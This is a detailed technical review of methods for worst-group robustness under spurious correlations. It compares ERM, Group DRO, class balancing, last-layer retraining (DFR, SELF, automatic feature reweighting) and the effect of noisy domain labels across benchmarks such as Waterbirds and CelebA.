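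The argument about lost data is doubtful. The best upweighted model trained for two passes, enough to draw about 64% of the pairs in the largest group at least once, while downsampling keeps 2.3% of that group. If missing data were the main problem, upweighting should do far better than downsampling, but it leads by only 0.7 points. The other part of the account is more convincing, because the smallest group on MultiNLI is not the hardest, and only Group DRO adjusts to difficulty.

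(Idrissi and colleagues make a similar argument about CelebA. They calculate that upweighting draws only 44% of the majority examples in three passes. By their own formula, 44% is the figure for one pass, if a pass draws as many images as the training set contains. Three passes give over 80%.)

### How tuning changes the price of labels

The wider search raised ERM's scores much more than Group DRO's. The next table compares the results with those Sagawa and colleagues reported in the Group DRO paper.

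| Benchmark | ERM, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Group DRO, 2020 | Group DRO, 2021 | Gap, 2020 | Gap, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 85.5 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 27.7 | 1.6 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 79.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 41.1 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 67.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 |

If the 2020 Group DRO scores are the right ceiling, better tuning of ERM alone closes 79% of the gap on Waterbirds and 78% on CelebA, but only 11% on MultiNLI. The training labels for Waterbirds appear to be worth 28 points in the 2020 results, but only 2 to 4 points in the 2021 results, depending on the labelled method.

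The study does not isolate which setting made the difference. The best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of 4 images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128. On CelebA, the best ERM model also used batches of 128, but with a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1.

The improvement in ERM still depends on domain labels, because Idrissi and colleagues found these settings by comparing worst-group scores on the validation set. The 85.5% on Waterbirds therefore required 1,199 domain labels.

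### What happens without validation labels

To see how much the validation labels contribute, Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings again, this time by average validation accuracy. In a separate test, they kept the labelled validation set but considered only models trained with the weakest weight decay and without early stopping. The figures are worst-group test accuracies averaged over the four benchmarks.

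| Method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Weak regularization only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 |
| Class upweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Class downsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 |
| Group upweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Group downsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Choosing models by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. Just Train Twice, which is designed to avoid domain labels, loses 19.7 points and ends up below ERM. Training with domain labels does little to prevent the drop, since Group DRO still loses 14.9 points. Part of the reason may be that average accuracy tends to favour weak regularization and long training, and only group downsampling keeps nearly all of its worst-group accuracy under those conditions (last column).

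ERM with a labelled validation set scores 73.5%. No method in the study scores as high without one, not even Group DRO with a domain label on every training example. Idrissi and colleagues therefore conclude that domain labels are most critical for model selection "and not so much during training".

One way to test this conclusion is to take the best method for each combination of labels.

| | No domain labels in validation | Domain labels in validation |
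|---|---|---|
| No domain labels in training | 63.1 (class upweighting) | 76.2 (class upweighting) |
| Domain labels in training | 68.4 (group downsampling) | 80.5 (Group DRO) |

Validation labels add 13.1 points without training labels and 12.1 with them. Training labels add 5.3 points without validation labels and 4.3 with them. The order of adding them hardly matters, and validation labels add more than twice as many points either way. There are also far fewer validation labels than training labels, about an eighth as many on CelebA.

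But the comparison depends on what replaces the domain labels in validation. Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a model, and people without domain labels don't have to use it. They can use the class labels to choose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues did not try this. The case with domain labels in training but none in validation is also artificial, because anyone who has labelled the training set can hold some of it out for validation.

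### Choosing by the worst class

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. They tested 16 random settings per method and trained more than 10,000 models. When domain labels were missing from training, methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. When the labels were also missing from validation, the researchers selected models by worst-class accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy.

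Each cell of the table gives the average worst-group accuracy, first over all twelve datasets and then over the four standard benchmarks. The second average is calculated from the scores on each dataset.

| Method | Labels in training and validation | Labels in validation only | No domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.0 / 65.6 | 60.5 / 64.9 | 59.9 / 64.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 64.2 / 68.9 | 62.6 / 67.4 | 60.1 / 58.9 |
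| Upweighting | 70.8 / 79.5 | 65.1 / 72.9 | 63.6 / 66.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 / 78.6 | 65.6 / 72.6 | 64.5 / 66.8 |

The scores in the first column are somewhat too high because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their accuracy on the test set, to find the best possible performance. Choosing models this way raises ERM's score by 1.5 points over the twelve datasets, even though ERM doesn't use domain labels in training.

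Over all twelve datasets, upweighting loses 5.7 points without training labels and only another 1.5 without validation labels. Even after allowing 1.5 points for selection on test data, the training labels are worth more, contrary to what Idrissi and colleagues found. On the four standard benchmarks, the two losses are about equal, at 6.6 and 6.7 points. The claim that labels matter mainly for model selection therefore holds if the alternative is to select models by average accuracy, but not if it is to select them by worst-class accuracy.

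Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training, using the best possible stopping point on the test set as the standard. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy was 2.4 points worse on average, and stopping at the highest overall accuracy was 10.2 points worse. They call the worst-class rule "surprisingly effective", which is fair for the average but overstates how well it works on CelebA, where class upweighting scores 81.5% with a labelled validation set and 69.6% with the worst-class rule.

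The composition of the validation set explains why. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set are men. If a model recognises 90% of the blond women and 60% of the blond men, its accuracy on the blond class is still 88%. In Waterbirds, half of the validation images in each class come from the minority group, so poor accuracy on that group lowers the class accuracy much more. A practitioner whose validation set has the same imbalance as the training data is closer to the CelebA case.

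The baseline problem reappears in this comparison. On Waterbirds, group upweighting scores 86.9%, close to the 87.6% in the 2021 study, but ERM scores only 69.1%, so the labels seem to be worth 17.8 points instead of 2.1. For images, Yang and colleagues list a search over learning rates and batch sizes of 64 to 128, but they don't list weight decay or the very small batches that worked best for ERM in 2021. These omissions may account for much of the difference.

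### Validation sets with very few minority examples

Using group labels in the validation set to choose settings can also make results worse. One of the twelve datasets, CXRMultisite, combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that the hospital predicts pneumonia. The smallest group is 0.2% of the data, so the validation set of 19,891 images has only about 34 from that group. Class upweighting scored 51.9% when Yang and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy and 61.4% when they used worst-class accuracy. Group DRO also scored 10 points higher without the validation group labels. With so few images from the smallest group, chance errors probably made worst-group accuracy unreliable for choosing settings.

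Two recent papers support that explanation. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares settings chosen by worst-group loss with settings chosen by total loss. Tuning for the worst group improved worst-group performance with 26,000 training points per run. With 260 points, tuning this way was unreliable and sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the validation set has only two minority examples and a long search can find a model that gets both right by luck. The paper selects models by the average of the group accuracies, which has the same problem.

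The advice to spend a small labelling budget on validation has a limit, because the number of examples from the rarest group matters more than the total number of labels. A random sample of 1,000 CelebA photographs, for example, contains about nine blond men.

Researchers still rely heavily on group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses the final model of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that otherwise use no group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how any of the methods would perform without labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* explicitly lists Just Train Twice as a method supervised by validation group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests selection by average, worst-class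 and worst-group accuracy, and uses worst-class accuracy when no group labels are available.

### When class balancing helps and when it collapses

Class balancing is the easiest alternative to domain labels, and in the results of Yang and colleagues its value depends on how unequal the classes are. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with strong class imbalance, ERM scores 41.7% on the worst group and class upweighting scores 73.7%, both without any domain labels. Group upweighting with domain labels reaches 75.7%, so class balancing achieves nearly all of the gain. On MetaShift, a cat-versus-dog task with nearly equal classes, class upweighting adds only one point to ERM's 82.1%.

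When Yang and colleagues chose settings on the labelled CelebA validation set, class upweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 81.5%, but the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.3% to 63.2%. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, which worst-group accuracy does not measure.

Long training is another risk. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned larger, newer image networks and BERT with standard settings and no early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, class upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but with more training it fell back to no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the small group inside the rarer class. On CelebA, 20 passes over the data with balanced classes draw each image of a blond person about 67 times and each image of a non-blond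 person about 12 times. The network can then memorize the 1,387 images of blond men instead of learning what they have in common with images of blond women.

The effect was milder in the 2021 results. With weak regularization and no early stopping, class upweighting lost 6.5 points on average but stayed 5.6 points ahead of ERM. Idrissi and colleagues still used group labels to tune the learning rate and batch size in that test, which may have excluded the settings that lead to a collapse. LaBonte and colleagues note that well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, but the right time to stop is hard to find without labels.

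The two studies also disagree about class downsampling. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it because it scored below ERM on average. LaBonte and colleagues argue that it does harm only when the larger class contains a small minority group. In Waterbirds, downsampling the landbirds cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so downsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. The 2021 scores fit this rule on both datasets, with class downsampling 3.1 points below ERM on Waterbirds and level with it on CelebA. The rule does not explain the 10-point loss on CivilComments, where neither group in the larger class is small. It is also hard to apply without domain labels, because it requires knowing whether the larger class contains a small group.

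LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that downsamples the larger class to two or three times the size of the smaller one, then upweights to remove the remaining imbalance. This mixture was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain downsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%). Selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. That agrees with Yang and colleagues, but it is an easier test because the choice was among a few balancing methods rather than full sets of training settings.

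Class balancing also changes the effect of network size. LaBonte and colleagues found that with a suitable balancing method, larger pretrained networks usually did better on the worst group. With the wrong method or none, larger networks did not consistently do better and sometimes did worse. Unbalanced classes may therefore explain part of the harm that earlier studies attributed to large networks.

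*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) repeats the findings about collapse and downsampling, but this thesis is not an independent check because Zhang co-authored the 2024 paper. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, from the same research group, partly explains why class balancing works. When only the last layer is refitted on class-balanced data, most of the gain comes from the groups also becoming more equal. Refitting can also recover the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced network when the original training used a worse balancing method.

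## Last-layer retraining: how many labelled examples are enough

Idrissi and colleagues used their labelled validation sets only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains the last layer on the labelled validation set. It comes close to Group DRO on the standard benchmarks without domain labels on the training set.

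### Deep feature reweighting

ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. DFR replaces only that layer:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training set, with no balancing and no early stopping.
2. Run the labelled validation images through the network, record their features, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
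3. Keep every image of the smallest group and an equally large random selection from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these images by minimizing the loss plus λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|, where the θⱼ are the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random selections and average the ten sets of weights.

The added term in step 4 is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each balanced selection has 532 images for 2,048 features. Without a penalty, many classifiers would fit those images perfectly. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging matters most on CelebA, where a single selection gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%. To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fit on half of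 the validation set and score on the other half, then refit on the whole set.

The last layer also needs examples that the network has not trained on. DFR reached 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments when the balanced selection came from the training set, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% when it came from the validation set. The network's features for a photograph of a blond man it has already fitted differ from its features for a new one, so the refitted layer learns from unrepresentative examples. Removing the minority groups from the first stage of training raised DFR to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, even though the CelebA network had then trained on no blond men before the refit.

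### Scores and label counts

The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in percent, that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The label counts include those in the validation set. Each CivilComments label consists of eight yes-or-no entries.

| Benchmark | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | Domain labels, DFR | Domain labels, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 1,199 | 5,994 |
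| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 19,867 | 182,637 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82,462 | 288,637 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 45,180 | 314,218 |

On average, DFR scores 81.5% and Group DRO scores 82.0%, but DFR needs between 11% and 29% as many labels. On CelebA, Group DRO uses the 162,770 training labels and leads DFR by 0.6 points, which is less than the standard deviation across DFR's runs. Group DRO's lead is clear only on MultiNLI.

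The ERM scores in the table come from networks not tuned for the worst group, so they exaggerate DFR's gain. The ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues are a fairer comparison because they were tuned with the same validation labels. DFR scores higher than these models by 7.4 points on Waterbirds, 8.6 on CelebA and 7.1 on MultiNLI. Training on the validation labels therefore seems to add 7 to 9 points over only tuning with them.

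DFR beats Group DRO on Waterbirds because it fits its last layer to the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, whereas Group DRO trains on the 56 in the training set and uses the 133 only for tuning. The argument for treating Group DRO as a ceiling applies only when both methods train on the same examples, which they don't here.

### What the frozen features contain

Refitting the last layer can only recombine features the network already has, so DFR can work only if a network that classifies birds by their background has also encoded the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the ordinary images to 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained only on images whose background matched the bird, went from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained on images with grey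 backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether training with domain labels produces better features than ERM. They trained networks by ERM, class upweighting, group upweighting and Group DRO, then refitted each network's last layer on group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, ERM's score rose from 68.8% to 91.1% after the refit, while Group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. They found the same pattern on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. After the refit, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points.

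Refitting the last layer did not improve the best Group DRO models, except on the satellite images, where the validation set is more recent than the training set. Group DRO had apparently already found a nearly optimal last layer. Strong regularization also seems to act mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. If domain labels mostly improve the last layer, it makes sense that a small labelled set can work as well as a large one, because fitting a linear classifier takes far fewer examples than fitting a whole network.

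On Waterbirds, however, the networks in these experiments learn many of their bird features before ERM training, because they start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds and got 88.7%. A network that started from random weights and trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9% after the refit. The order is reversed on CelebA, where the ImageNet network without CelebA training got 73.1% and the network trained on CelebA alone got 85.0%. CelebA is therefore much better evidence that ERM itself learns the right cue. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

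Changing the network also raised the labelled scores well above those for ResNet-50. ConvNext Large, a newer image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ERM and a refit. Across 78 models on each dataset, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose roughly in line with average accuracy. A labelled score is therefore at most a ceiling for the network used, and a better pretrained network can matter more than the choice between DFR and Group DRO.

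The features that feed the last layer do not always capture the right cue. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the class. Retraining the last layer could not recover the vehicle well if the digit had matched the class in every image used to train the network, but it could if the digit had matched in 99% of them. They also measured how often an ImageNet network classifies objects by shape when shape and texture conflict. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this share from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

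Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard key information before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers and find significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Their method still keeps the network frozen, but it does not rely on the final features being sufficient.

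### How few labelled examples are enough

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, varied the number of minority examples. They began with a group-balanced set for retraining the last layer, which on CelebA had 92 photographs per group, 368 in all. They then replaced some of the blond men, the minority group, with blond women, which kept the total and the class balance the same.

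| Blond men among the 368 photographs | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|
| 92 | 88.7% |
| 46 | 83.7% |
| 23 | 78.2% |
| about 12 | 72.0% |
| about 2 | 61.1% |

With 368 labelled photographs, the refit scored about as well as Group DRO with 182,637 labels. The bottom row shows how much class balancing contributes alone. A refit with almost no blond men still scored 17 points higher than ERM, which scored 44.1% on the same dataset.

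The need for minority examples differs between datasets. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with a fortieth of the original minority examples and 76.1% with all of them, so class balancing accounts for nearly the whole gain over ERM. On MultiNLI it rose only from 67.3% to 68.3%. On Waterbirds, a quarter of the minority images gave 73.6% and the full number 90.4%. (LaBonte and colleagues write that the first quarter of the minority data brings 67% of the gain on average. Their own table gives 56% at that point, and 67% only at three eighths.)

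More photographs have to be labelled than the refit uses, because the rare blond men must first be found. LaBonte and colleagues drew the refit photographs from half of the CelebA validation set, 9,934 photographs in which about one in a hundred shows a blond man. Class labels can narrow the search. About 1,530 of those photographs show blond people, and labelling the gender of only these would find all the blond men. Another 200 or so gender labels on the other photographs would complete the balanced selection. The total would be around 1,700 domain labels, under 1% of what Group DRO uses. The refit used fixed settings, so it would not need a separate set for tuning.

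With very few labels, DFR has lower worst-group accuracy than ERM. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski et al., 2023) reports this result for DFR with five labelled Waterbirds images, because the last layer overfitted to them.

### Predicting the missing labels

A small labelled set can also train a model that predicts the domain of every other example. *Spread Spurious Attribute* does this and then runs Group DRO on the predicted labels.

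The domain predictor learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. For an unlabelled example, its own most likely answer serves as the label, but only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. With one threshold for all groups, the predictor would become confident about the large groups first and its answers would drift towards them. *Spread Spurious Attribute* therefore sets a separate threshold for each group g so that

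labelled examples in g + confident predictions in g ≤ the same sum for the smallest group.

If the smallest group has 5 labelled examples and 295 confident predictions, a group with 100 labelled examples can add only its 200 most confident predictions. The predictor labels only the training examples it did not train on, so the procedure has to run several times on different splits. The true labels are then reused to tune Group DRO.

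Using the full validation set as labelled data, this method scores 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Its average of 81.3% is practically the same as DFR's with the same number of labels. On MultiNLI, DFR trails Group DRO by 3.0 points. This method recovers 1.9 of them, so most of the shortfall comes from how DFR uses its labels rather than how few it has.

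The paper also reports that, with a twentieth of these labels, the method's worst-group accuracy is comparable to that of Group DRO with every label. A twentieth is 993 labels on CelebA and 4,123 on MultiNLI, or 0.5% and 1.4% of the number Group DRO uses. A random 993 CelebA photographs contain only about nine blond men. That can be enough to train the predictor, because it has to tell men from women, and both are common. It is harder to explain why tuning works with so few, since an accuracy measured on nine photographs is very noisy.

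Predicted labels contain errors, and Group DRO treats each one as certain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) replaces them with probabilities. If a predictor gives a waterbird a 70% chance of being on land, 0.7 of the image's loss counts toward the group of waterbirds on land and 0.3 toward waterbirds on water. A group's size, n, is the sum of its probabilities, and the method uses this n in the C/√n adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues introduced for small groups. When every probability is 0 or 1, the method is ordinary Group DRO.

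### SELF: retraining where two models disagree

DFR needs domain labels to select a balanced set. LaBonte and colleagues try to find a useful set without them. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), picks the n held-out examples that score highest on some measure and finetunes the last layer on them with balanced classes. SELF starts from the ERM weights instead of fitting new ones because the set is so small (20, 100 or 500 examples).

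In the misclassification version, the score is the ERM model's loss, so the method picks that model's worst mistakes. In the early-stop disagreement version, the score is the difference between the final ERM model's predictions and those of a copy saved earlier in training. A third version compares the final model's predictions with and without dropout, which switches off random units in the last layer. The last two versions need class labels only for the chosen examples.

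Suppose that both models compute a score α · core + β · spurious from the same two features, and that α + β is the same for both. The difference between their scores is then

(β₁ − β₂) · (spurious − core).

The two features partly cancel in the second bracket when they point the same way, as in a majority example, and add up when they point in opposite directions, as in a minority example. With a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 2, the bracket has size 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority. The models therefore disagree more about the minority, whichever model relies more on the spurious feature.

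Just Train Twice, by contrast, needs the early model to be the more biased one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during ERM training, so the early model was less biased. The table compares the versions. Its CivilComments scores are for the four coarse groups, so they are not comparable with the 70.1% above.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
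| ERM with class balancing | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| Last layer refitted with class balancing | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 | 77.9 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 79.2 |
| SELF, misclassifications | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 79.2 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 81.7 |
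| DFR | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 | 83.0 |

On average, DFR gains 13.1 points over class-balanced ERM. Retraining the last layer on randomly chosen examples gains 9.3 points, and choosing the examples by early-stop disagreement adds another 2.5, bringing the total to within 1.3 points of DFR. So most of the benefit comes from retraining the last layer on fresh, class-balanced data. Random selection is less reliable, however, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points on CelebA.

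On Waterbirds, the refit without domain labels could match DFR because the validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. When LaBonte and colleagues instead held out 5% of the ordinary training set for the class-balanced refit, it reached 72.4%, no better than class-balanced ERM trained on the full training set.

It is not clear why disagreement works on the other datasets. On CelebA, blond men made up 1% of the held-out data, 2% of the examples that early-stop disagreement selected, and 25% of the misclassified examples, yet the disagreement and misclassification versions scored about the same. On MultiNLI, the misclassification version improved accuracy on the worst group even though the adjusted last layer got almost none of the selected examples right. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that group balance alone does not explain the success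 of last-layer retraining.

SELF still uses domain labels to choose n, the learning rate and the early checkpoint. In the main experiments, these labels cover half of the validation set, which is about 600 images on Waterbirds and 9,934 on CelebA. With only 1% of these labels, or 6 and 99 images, SELF's results stayed about the same, while DFR's dropped more.

### Weighting examples by the first model's errors

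Automatic feature reweighting, the method of Qiu and colleagues, takes its held-out data from the training set. They train a network by ERM on 80% of the training examples and refit the last layer on the remaining 20%, with more weight on examples the network gets wrong. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i, the weight is

μᵢ = b(yᵢ) · exp(−γ · pᵢ) / Σⱼ b(yⱼ) · exp(−γ · pⱼ),

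where b(y) is 1 divided by the number of examples in class y. With γ = 0 this is class balancing. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 weighs 37 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. The refit minimizes

Σᵢ μᵢ · ℓᵢ + λ · ‖θ − θ_ERM‖²,

and the penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

The first model can train to the end, unlike in Just Train Twice, because it is evaluated on examples it has never seen. On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups receive 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is not far from equal. The method takes about 6% more time than ERM, compared with 205% more for Just Train Twice.

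| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 78.6 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |

The largest gap to DFR is on CelebA. Blond women outnumber blond men by 16 to 1, and the network is also fairly poor at recognising the women, so they receive much of the extra weight. No value of γ balanced the groups. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to compute weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, solely to make the group totals equal, but it failed too. When they used true group labels to weight the same 20% of the data, worst-group accuracy rose by about 4 points, to as much as 86%. This is an unusually clean measurement of what domain labels add, because the network, the examples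 and the retrained layer were the same.

The method still needs labelled validation data to choose γ, λ and the stopping time. Qiu and colleagues report that five labelled images are enough for nearly the full gain on Waterbirds. With few labels, the method beat DFR on three of the four benchmarks. On CelebA, DFR overtook it as the number of labels grew.

Five labels is too optimistic an estimate of what is needed, because choosing the range of γ values to search is much of the tuning. The search covered γ from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, from 1 to 3 on CelebA and from 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI. In a test with fixed settings, γ = 8 gave 84.1% on Waterbirds but 61.0% on CelebA, while γ = 2 gave 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Someone with a new dataset and five labels would not know which range to search.

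### Whether equal group weights are the best use of the labels

DFR balances the groups by discarding examples. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) confirms that upweighting is statistically equivalent to this downsampling. If the features follow a mixture of normal distributions, mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, reaches the same worst-group accuracy, and all three methods beat ordinary training. The paper does not establish how the three differ on small samples.

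Experiments conflict on whether downsampling the larger groups works better than sampling all groups equally. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on CelebA's validation set with equal sampling, without discarding any examples, and got 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. They attribute the gap to downsampling, but their DFR runs also used an L1 penalty, an average over ten fits and a different optimizer. LaBonte and colleagues changed only the balancing and got 87.0% with equal sampling and 88.1% with downsampling. On the other three datasets, equal sampling was ahead by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Most of the 20-point gap must therefore have another cause, and neither form of balancing is clearly better.

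Both forms aim for equal group totals, which may not be the best target. Stromberg and colleagues propose corrected class weights that favour the rare class more strongly when data are scarce. They conclude that these beat inverse-size weights across several datasets, feature dimensions and degrees of imbalance. But the correction is large only for very small datasets, and would barely change a refit on the full CelebA validation set.

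The learned weights of Qiao and colleagues are a stronger challenge to equal totals. Like DFR, their method refits only the last layer, and it uses the same labelled validation sets. It matches DFR on Waterbirds, trails it by 1.3 points on CelebA, and leads by 1.6 on CivilComments and 3.8 on MultiNLI. Its network trains on slightly less data, which should be a disadvantage if anything. Using DFR as the labelled reference on MultiNLI therefore sets the ceiling nearly 4 points too low, even for methods that retrain only the last layer.

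## When the domain labels are wrong

Group balancing relies on the recorded domain of every example. If an annotator marks a blond woman in CelebA as a man, her photograph joins the smallest group and gets that group's large weight. Stromberg and colleagues measured the harm from such errors by flipping domain labels at random before retraining the last layer. One index lists their paper under the title *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*. Their experiments support that advice when 10 to 15% or more of the labels are wrong, but not at the 5% mentioned in the abstract.

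### How a few wrong labels undo the balancing

In their noise model, every domain label has the same probability p of being wrong. Most examples belong to majority groups, so most wrong labels mark a majority-group example as belonging to a minority group.

Suppose a class has 5,000 examples, of which 200 belong to its minority group, and 10% of the domain labels are wrong.

| Recorded group | Truly minority | Truly majority | Total |
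|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 180 | 480 | 660 |
| Majority | 20 | 4,320 | 4,340 |

Only 27% of the 660 examples labeled as minority are truly minority examples. Downsampling keeps all 660 and a random 660 of the other 4,340, which include about 3 more true minority examples. The supposedly balanced class therefore has 183 true minority examples out of 1,320.

With two equally common classes of this kind, each minority group is a share π = 2% of the whole dataset. Its recorded share is

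π̃ = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π),

which comes to 6.6%. After balancing by the recorded labels, its true share is

(1 − p)π / (4π̃) + pπ / (4(1/2 − π̃)),

or 6.9%, when it should be 25%. Upweighting gives the recorded groups equal weight instead of equal size, which leads to the same true shares.

### What the theorem covers

Stromberg and colleagues prove that, as p rises to 50%, the worst-group accuracy of both balancing methods falls steadily to that of ERM. Their theorem assumes:

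- unlimited data, and a linear classifier trained with squared loss
- two equally common classes and two domains, with minority groups of equal size
- features distributed symmetrically around each group's mean, with the same covariance in every group
- the same shift between classes in both domains, in a direction unrelated to the shift between domains.

If s is the distance between the class means and t the distance between the domain means, both in standard deviations, the proof gives

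worst-group accuracy = Φ( (s² − c·t²) / (2√(s² + c²·t²)) ), where c = (1 − 4π) / (1 + 2π(1 − 2π)t²).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (if the features are normal), π is the true share of each minority group after balancing, and c measures how much the classifier relies on the domain. The paper sometimes states the result with a different denominator, but the derivation leads to this one. The last column of the next table shows the formula's results for s = t = 3, with minority groups of 2% each.

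| Wrong domain labels | Recorded share of each minority group | True share after balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 87.4% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 65.2% |

Wrong labels reduce group balance faster than they reduce worst-group accuracy. With 5% of labels wrong, the minority share loses more than half of its increase, while worst-group accuracy loses about a fifth of its gain over ERM.

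Group balancing falls to the level of ERM only when the classes are the same size. When half the domain labels are wrong, the recorded domain is random, so balancing the recorded groups amounts to balancing the classes. On CelebA, where blond people are rare, refitting the last layer with balanced classes gives about 74%, compared with 44% without balancing. Group balancing with random domain labels should therefore still beat the plain refit there by about 30 points.

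### RAD-UW: a deliberately biased model

To avoid domain labels in training, Stromberg and colleagues propose regularized annotation of domains with upweighting (RAD-UW). It works on the frozen features of a network trained by ERM:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the retraining data with a very strong L1 penalty, which forces it to use few features.
2. Mark every example that this classifier gets wrong as a minority example.
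3. Refit the last layer on all the examples, again with an L1 penalty, and multiply the loss on each marked example by a constant.

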